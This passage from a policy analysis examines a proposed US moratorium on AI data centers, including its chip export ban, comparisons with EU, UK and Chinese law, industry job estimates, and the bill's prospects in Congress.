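A foreign country would need statutes or regulations comparable to everything in section 3(b)(1), which covers AI products, workers and data centers. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China would each fall short:

| Condition | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approves AI products before release | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Policies prevent job displacement | Partly | Partly | Partly |
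| The public shares Big Tech's wealth | Through ordinary taxes | Slightly | Through ordinary taxes |
| Communities can reject data centers | Varies by country | Not conclusively | No |
| New AI data centers receive no subsidies | No | No | No |

The EU has the broadest AI law of the three, the AI Act of 2024. It sets requirements for high-risk products such as hiring software, but mostly lets companies assess their own compliance. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a government's approval to release a model. EU law also requires employers to consult workers before mass layoffs, which may delay job losses without preventing them. The EU most clearly fails the subsidy condition, because in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help build very large AI computing sites.

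Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but largely through voluntary agreements with developers. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, which arguably shares a little of Big Tech's wealth. Its planning system doesn't give communities the final decision. In 2025, ministers approved a large data center in Abbots Langley, a village near London, after the local council had rejected it.

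China comes closest to meeting condition (A). Since 2023, it has required companies to register many public chatbots with regulators, who assess them before launch. But the rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a review that enforces political censorship is hard to compare with one meant to protect civil rights. China would also fail the labor condition, because workers there cannot form independent unions.

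The wealth condition is hard to apply to other countries because it requires companies to share their wealth "with the people of the United States". Other countries are unlikely to require that. A comparable French law, for example, would presumably benefit people in France.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to decide which countries have "comparable" laws, a term that leaves some room for judgment. A Secretary who wanted to help US allies could emphasize Europe's AI rules and strong labor protections, but would find it much harder to explain how a country that subsidizes AI data centers has laws comparable to a ban on such subsidies.

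The United States has used this kind of test before. A 1989 law bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the government certifies that the exporting country has comparable protections or that its fishing doesn't threaten turtles. Officials could compare foreign rules with the ones American shrimpers already followed, whereas under section 4 they would have to compare foreign laws with the bill's description of laws that Congress had not yet written.

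World Trade Organization judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the shrimp law unfairly, and accepted a more flexible version in 2001. The Act's ban would be harder to defend, because it would require other countries to have safeguards that the United States itself lacked. Trade rules also generally prohibit export bans, so the government would probably have to rely on the national security exception.

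The export ban would outlast the moratorium unless Congress repealed it too, so other countries could face stricter conditions than the United States. Suppose Congress ended the moratorium in 2029 with a law that covered only AI testing and electricity bills. American companies could build data centers again, but section 4 would still require other countries to meet every condition.

### An AI chip on its way from Taiwan to the Gulf

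Suppose NVIDIA designs an AI chip in California, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a server company ships it from Taiwan to an AI data center in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The ban would apply even though the chip never enters the United States.

The shipment is a reexport because the chip goes from one foreign country to another. The borrowed definition covers only items "subject to controls" under US law. This chip is one of them because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of the rule for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide.

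The chip's use in an AI data center satisfies the next part of the test. The last part depends on the UAE's laws, which don't meet the lifting conditions. The country doesn't allow independent trade unions, for example. The Secretary would therefore have to prohibit the shipment.

Current policy is almost the opposite of the proposed ban. In July 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a license, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, as well as American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. Saudi Arabia did not get the same exemption.

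The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, could lead to a different result for the same chip. It describes a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", and a chip made in Taiwan is arguably not of US origin. The word "advanced" also suggests a much narrower range of hardware than the bill covers. But the summary omits the bill's limit to AI uses, which makes it broader in that respect.

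The ban would cover hardware less evenly than the bill's definition of hardware suggests. It would apply to an ordinary network switch shipped from Texas to an AI data center in Abu Dhabi, but it might not apply to a similar switch made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing doesn't cover every product that contains a chip.

### What the ban leaves out

Foreign customers could still rent computers in the United States. A Saudi company that trains a model on servers in Virginia gets the computing power without any hardware being exported. The moratorium would limit how much capacity US data centers could add, but foreign companies could compete for existing capacity, and its owners could then charge more.

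The ban also does not cover AI models or other software. An American company could still sell access to its newest model in every country the ban cut off from chips, and could publish the model's weights. This fits poorly with the sponsors' concern about jobs, because a foreign employer can replace workers with a model that runs in the United States.

The ban also would not cover machines for making chips. The machines contain integrated circuits, but their buyers use them in factories rather than to train or run AI. American companies could therefore still help other countries build a rival chip industry, except where existing controls prevent it.

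### How current controls differ

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep computing power from China and other countries that the government considers security threats.

| | Current chip controls | The Act's export ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Mainly advanced chips and systems that contain them | Any product with a chip, if it is for a covered AI use |
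| Destinations | Vary by country and company | Every country without comparable laws |
| Licenses | Available in many cases | None |
| Remote use of chips abroad | Partly covered | Not covered |

Even China can get some advanced chips under current rules. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell it certain models, including NVIDIA's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and an outside laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). The Act would prohibit such a sale to an AI data center in China, or to one in Canada or Japan if that country's laws were not comparable.

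Chinese companies had been able to avoid the limits on buying chips by renting them in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this remote use in November. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

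"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on how many calculations a chip does per second and the length of the numbers it uses. About 760 H200 chips would reach that level. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit can apply to several linked data centers together, so an operator could not avoid it by dividing the chips among them. The rule also covers a data center that takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. Sites that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

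This rule partly addresses a problem that section 4 does not cover. It depends on someone exporting, reexporting or transferring hardware, so it would not normally apply to a Chinese company that rents a computer in Virginia.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Act has no such exception, so it would stop Microsoft and Amazon from equipping their own AI data centers in those countries.

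Existing export controls would remain in force alongside the Act's ban. Section 4 depends on the buyer's location, while the controls on China also depend on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. If Ireland adopted comparable laws, a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary might satisfy section 4 but would still need a license for advanced chips.

### How existing penalties might apply

Section 4 contains no penalties, but the 2018 export law does. A person who willfully violates that law can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine without proving intent, up to the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The seller in an illegal $100 million chip shipment could therefore be fined $200 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which might hurt it more than a fine.

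Whether these penalties applied would depend on how the Secretary carried out the ban, because they cover violations of the 2018 law and of regulations issued under it. The Act borrows definitions from that law but does not amend it. The simplest way to make the penalties apply would be to add the ban to the existing export regulations. An exporter might object that the 2018 law allows controls only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy. The government could answer that persuading other countries to regulate AI is a foreign policy goal, and that Congress had specifically ordered this ban.

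The export ban would also require the Secretary to act. The moratorium directly forbids construction, but section 4 instructs the Secretary to "prohibit" exports. Until the Secretary issued a rule or order, an exporter could argue that its shipments were still legal. BIS can move quickly, and its November rule took effect on the day of publication, but a Secretary who opposed the ban could delay it.

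### Would it stop a global race?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop countries from racing to eliminate jobs or build an AI that "destroys the planet". If only the United States stopped building data centers, other countries could use American chips to catch up. The ban would make that harder, and would partly address the objection that companies would build their data centers abroad instead.

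The export ban would also give the United States a bargaining tool. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so a country that wanted them would have a reason to change its laws. Hassabis and Amodei both said they would support slowing down if others did too, and the ban is an attempt to get others to slow down.

Section 4 requires much more than a slowdown in AI development. If Japan agreed to stop training more powerful models and let American inspectors check, it still could not buy chips for its existing AI data centers without comparable rules on jobs, subsidies and unions. A treaty limiting AI development would therefore not satisfy section 4 by itself, and the Act does not direct the president to negotiate with other countries.

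The other main objection is that buyers would turn to other suppliers. The Chinese company Huawei already makes AI chips, but it would struggle to replace American ones quickly, partly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. For the first few years, many countries would probably have fewer or worse chips, which is what the sponsors want.

The objection becomes stronger over time, because a ban on nearly every country would give Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states a reason to pay for alternatives together. They have much of what they would need. South Korean companies make advanced memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The foreign direct product rule could still cover chips made with American equipment, but the United States relies on other governments to help enforce its controls.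 The Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and they would have less reason to continue if the United States treated their data centers like China's.

Current policy puts more weight on keeping foreign customers. In a 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The 2018 law also treats competitiveness in global markets as part of national security. This approach keeps other countries dependent on American chips but helps them build AI faster, so it does little about the race that worries the sponsors.

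Congress might preserve more of the leverage by limiting the ban to advanced chips and exempting countries that accept verifiable limits on training powerful models. Allies could meet that condition without rewriting their labor and tax laws, and would have a reason to help enforce the ban against countries that refused.

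## Who supports and opposes the Act, and how strong are their arguments?

The Act's supporters are mainly progressive Democrats and environmental and consumer groups. The data center industry and the Trump administration oppose a moratorium. Daly reported in March 2026 that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea.

Many other people now call for a moratorium, but not always the one in this Act. Progressive Secretary's letter-writing page, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act.”*, asks Congress to support S. 4214 and H.R. 9442. It names Demand Progress and People Power United among the groups whose campaigns it supports. *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition from the media advocacy group Free Press Action, asks for a federal moratorium without mentioning the Act. Some politicians want a halt in one state, or a national halt with a single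 condition.

### Would a halt give Congress time?

Sanders argues that AI is changing faster than Congress can respond. Rep. Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, similarly says in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, 2026) that she is "not anti-AI" but that construction is outpacing Congress's ability to protect the communities that host data centers. Her press release describes a pause on "large" data centers and "major expansions", but the bill is stricter, since it covers some small sites and any upgrade.

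A good reason to stop construction before writing the rules is that any data center that opens while Congress debates could escape them. New rules often exempt existing buildings, as the Act's own condition (C) does, and a data center can operate for decades.

The halt would do less to slow AI itself, because developers also improve their methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued through a two-year halt, the same computers could by the end do work that would have needed eight times as many at the start. But the paper also found that growth in computing contributed more to progress than better methods did, and developers need computers to test new methods. A long halt would therefore probably slow AI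 considerably without stopping it.

Congress can also legislate while construction continues. The House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in the summer, and in September it held a hearing on a bill to make data centers pay for their water use (Davidson (2026), in *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*). Supporters of a halt could reply that the ratepayer bill was weak and stalled in the Senate. They expect a halt to give them more bargaining power, though not over lawmakers who are happy for the halt to continue.

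### Why not leave it to towns and states?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that local bans cannot solve the problem alone. Its paper *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. People in Memphis still share the same air and water, but they have even less say over the project. A data center in one town can also raise electricity bills throughout a utility's service area.

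This is a strong argument for a national rule, but not necessarily for a halt. If every data center in the country had to meet the same standards on pollution and electricity costs, a developer could not escape them by moving to the next county. A halt is useful mainly if Congress needs time to write those standards.

The AI Now Institute lists the Act as a strong example but recommends a "time-bound" moratorium, during which states, local governments and utility regulators would write their own rules. The Act's moratorium has no time limit, and only Congress can end it. The institute also wants any federal regulations to leave states free to adopt stricter ones. The Act doesn't guarantee this, so the later laws that end the moratorium could override state rules.

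### Do existing harms justify a halt?

Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that first called for a national halt, bases its case on harms that communities already experience. Rep. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, made the same case at the group's press conference on 17 November. Times Republican quoted her saying that data centers are "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water".

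The evidence for these harms varies. Local water shortages and pollution from gas plants are real problems at some sites. The effect on electricity bills depends on the region, and past data are more favorable to data centers than forecasts. Because the harms are uneven, they justify strict rules in the worst-affected places better than they justify a national halt.

The moratorium would also let existing data centers that cause harm keep running. A family living beside a noisy data center would still hear it, and the ban on upgrades could stop the owner from installing quieter fans. The moratorium would prevent harm from new sites, which matters most where developers plan to build a lot.

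Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that AI companies should not pass infrastructure costs on to households, but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026)). He would make developers pay the extra costs of power generation and transmission. If regulators could calculate each developer's share correctly, this would address the complaint about bills at a lower cost than a halt, but not noise, local pollution or the sponsors' concerns about AI.

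### The 4.7 million jobs

The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, opposed the Act before Sanders introduced it. Cy McNeill, who directs its work with the federal government, told the Washington Examiner that a halt would slow critical services, cost local governments billions in tax revenue and "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs". He also said that data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023.

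Both numbers come from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), a report the coalition commissioned from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC counted about 604,000 people working directly in the industry. It then used an economic model to estimate how many jobs depended on the industry's purchases and on household spending by its workers and suppliers. If a data center technician buys lunch at a café, for example, a small part of a café worker's job counts toward the 4.7 million.

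The study's definition of the industry is broad. It includes all businesses that mainly provide infrastructure for hosting or data processing, so it covers much more than AI. In an update for the same client, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), the definition is broader still:

| Jobs | 2023, first study | 2023, updated | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data center industry | 604,000 | 1,005,000 | 1,005,000 |
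| Elsewhere, from operations | 3,455,000 | 2,609,000 | 2,779,000 |
| Elsewhere, from capital spending | 620,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,711,000 |
| Total | 4,678,000 | 4,714,000 | 5,495,000 |

The new definition raised the 2023 count of direct jobs by two-thirds but hardly changed the total. Figures that depend so heavily on how industries are defined are not precise.

Existing data centers could stay open under the Act, so the most relevant row is capital spending, which covers construction and equipment. By that measure, "hundreds of thousands" is a reasonable estimate of the jobs a halt would put at risk, but 4.7 million is not. The row includes data centers that the Act would not cover, but it also stops in 2024, before companies started much larger projects.

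Some electricians and pipefitters whose jobs are at risk would find work on factories, hospitals or housing, though perhaps for less money or after a period of unemployment. PwC warns that its results describe activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created", and should not be used as forecasts. Neither study estimates the effect of a moratorium. Both also leave out the value that customers get from data center services, so they don't measure the full loss from having fewer data centers.

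The updated figures also partly support the Act's sponsors. Between 2023 and 2024, capital spending accounted for about 611,000 additional jobs, while direct employment in the industry rose by only 300. Most of the new work therefore depended on continued building.

McNeill said the $162 billion in taxes helps pay for schools, roads and public safety, but that total includes federal as well as state and local taxes. Personal income taxes and social insurance contributions, which go largely to the federal government, made up 58% of it. Property taxes, a main source of money for local schools, were $18.3 billion, or 11%. A halt could still seriously hurt a county that had planned its budget around a new data center campus.

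Unions have reasons to take different sides. North America's Building Trades Unions welcomes data centers because its members build them, while unions of office workers may worry more about what the computers will do. The office of Rep. Terri Sewell says labor organizations are among the groups endorsing the Act but does not name any.

McNeill's warning about digital services is weak for a short halt, because existing sites would keep running and companies could still build ordinary air-cooled data centers that do not run AI at scale. The warning is stronger for a long halt. As demand for computing grew, hospitals and small businesses that rent servers would have to compete with AI companies for space and would probably pay more.

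### Would companies build abroad?

The AI Now Institute's argument against local bans is also an argument against a national one. If a project can move from Memphis to Mississippi to avoid opposition, it may also be able to move from Texas to Canada. Many AI services can run far from their users, so American customers might notice little difference while American construction workers lost their jobs.

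The sponsors' answer to the concern that companies would build abroad is the export ban, since a data center in Canada would be of little use to an AI company without chips. An effective ban would leave most companies with nowhere else to build. If it failed, the United States would lose construction jobs and tax revenue while AI developed at nearly the same speed, which neither side wants.

The moratorium would start immediately, but the export ban might have to wait for a Commerce Department rule. In the meantime, companies with chips waiting for unfinished American data centers would have a strong incentive to ship them abroad. But foreign sites also need land, permits and power, so only those already nearly complete could use the chips quickly.

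### Would China take the lead?

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's work on AI, said that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Daly quotes him as writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026) quotes ProPublica's reporting that Burgum has tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. That gives him a financial interest in the outcome but doesn't make his argument wrong.

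The moratorium would not bind China, which could keep building data centers with its own chips. American companies would start with a large stock of computers, and the export ban would make it harder for China to get more American ones. The risk of the United States losing its lead to China would therefore be fairly low in the first months, but it would grow each year. This makes the objection much more serious for an Act with no end date than for a one-year pause.

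The lack of a defense exception also weakens the Act on national security grounds, but Congress could add one without changing much else.

How much losing the lead in AI would matter depends on what people fear most. Fetterman fears that a rival government will have more powerful AI than the United States. The sponsors worry that any country, including the United States, could build an AI that nobody can control, and being first would not protect against that. Someone who takes both dangers seriously would want an agreement with China, which the Act does not require.

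### What AI safety researchers have argued

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, not in construction. The Act could halt work on a bank's half-finished data center without stopping the training that most worried the signatories, because an AI company could respond by using more of its existing computers for training and fewer for serving customers.

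In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues give a reason for people worried about AI to focus on hardware. They argue that governments can regulate computing more easily than data or algorithms because large data centers are easy to find, chips are countable, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The paper discusses policies such as reporting requirements and limits on access, but doesn't propose a general halt on construction. It also warns that careless rules could threaten privacy or concentrate power.

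The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against pausing AI development in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. One of her concerns was that chips would keep improving during a pause on training, and AI would then advance suddenly when the pause ended. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. The Act would reduce the problem by preventing American companies from installing those chips in AI data centers, but chip designs would still improve, and companies would rush to install the best ones as soon as Congress allowed it.

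Belrose also warned that a pause without worldwide agreement would move research to less careful countries. This is a version of the argument that construction would move abroad, and it also depends on whether the export ban would work.

### One halt, many demands

The Act makes construction depend on agreement about many separate subjects. Apprenticeship rules for electricians are unrelated to whether an AI model is dangerous, but a dispute about either could keep the moratorium in place.

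The sponsors see these subjects as parts of one problem. They believe that data centers give a few companies the power to replace workers, and that those companies should not be able to build more until the public is protected. If the halt dealt only with electricity bills, it would end without addressing jobs, which the findings emphasize.

As a legislative strategy, though, the long list makes it harder to assemble a majority. A lawmaker who wants cheaper electricity has to accept a halt that may last until Congress shares out Big Tech's wealth. Several politicians have instead chosen one or two of the Act's subjects:

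- Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a data center bill of rights in a resolution that Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, presents as an alternative to Ocasio-Cortez's bill.
- A dozen Democrats in Congress want to limit or ban data centers on public lands only, Political Wire reported.
- Senate Democrats have backed the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centers that need at least 150 MW pay the grid costs they cause (Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).
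- Sen. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, supports a moratorium in his state.

Unlike the Act, Warnock's proposal would let a developer restart a project by improving it. According to Newsweek, the state would lift the moratorium for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution, or involve secrecy agreements and special deals. Under the Act, even a perfectly clean data center with union labor and full local support would have to wait for Congress to act.

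### Polls and ballot measures

After the midterm elections, Sanders wrote that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium. Polls by Gallup and the University of Massachusetts Amherst show wide opposition to data centers, but they do not establish majority support for a moratorium, because both questions were about data centers in the respondent's own area. Gallup found 71% of Americans opposed, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, as Cohen reported.

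People often oppose having something nearby that they accept elsewhere, such as a landfill or a prison. Someone who answered either poll might want a national halt, or might prefer the data center to go to another county. To test support for the Act, a poll would need to describe a national halt with no end date and explain what Congress would have to do to lift it.

In the November elections, voters in 10 states considered 41 ballot measures on data centers, and in all but one they supported some form of restriction or ban, according to Edwards. These votes had legal consequences, so they are harder to dismiss than poll answers. But they took place where data centers were already controversial enough to reach the ballot, and none of the measures concerned a national halt.

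Newsweek also found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. Their support may not have been the reason. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and if strong supporters of development were mostly Republicans, many would have lost anyway. Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed a moratorium, also lost his race for the Senate in Michigan.

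### The bills in Congress

The House bill had 14 cosponsors by the end of August, up from nine at its introduction. LegiScan lists the five additions as LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama, and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland. All 14 are Democrats, and together with Ocasio-Cortez they make up about 3% of the House. The records showed no hearing, vote or other action on either bill after its referral to committee.

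Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). But two months later he was not among the Act's cosponsors.

Few of Pallone's colleagues followed him. On 1 July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) described a moratorium as still "radioactive". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment", which left him free to support one later.

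By the end of July, Pallone was describing a halt as the alternative if Congress did not pass safeguards (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The Act would instead stop construction first and leave the safeguards for later.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and calls for a halt grew louder. On 11 November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). He listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority.

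Hawley did not endorse the Act. His spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to an article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. That demand resembles only one of the Act's conditions. Like the sponsors, Hawley favors compulsory AI testing and limits on tax breaks for data centers, and he has proposed both, but he has not made either a condition for ending a halt.

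The House Democrats who spoke on 17 November supported the Act. They included James McGovern, an original cosponsor, and Pingree, who had not cosponsored it by the end of August. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides when and how most major bills reach the House floor. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium but cannot cosponsor bills until they take office.

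The next day, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Top House Republican stands firm against data center bans* that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, still firmly opposed a pause. He can block the House bill in his committee until the current Congress ends.

| Politician | Position | Supports the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| McGovern, Pingree | National halt | Yes |
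| Pallone | National halt, at least if safeguards fail | Not a cosponsor in August |
| Hawley | National halt until rates are protected | Has not endorsed it |
| Warnock | Halt in Georgia | Has not cosponsored it |
| Sen. Roger Marshall (R-Kansas) | Local halts | Has not cosponsored it |
| Jeffries | Noncommittal in July | Not a cosponsor in August |
| Fetterman, Guthrie | No halt | No |

Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally. The table supports this distinction, and even the politicians who would stop construction disagree about when it should resume.

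Once both bills lapse in January, the sponsors would have to introduce new ones and sign up cosponsors again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a similar measure in the new Congress but that it was unclear how much support it would gain.

The Act would have a better chance of a hearing next year, especially if Pallone became chairman. It would still have little chance of becoming law while President Trump is in office. He supports data centers and said in September that communities that reject them want to end up "backwards and poor". Overriding his veto would require votes from many Republicans and from the Democrats who have not backed the Act so far.
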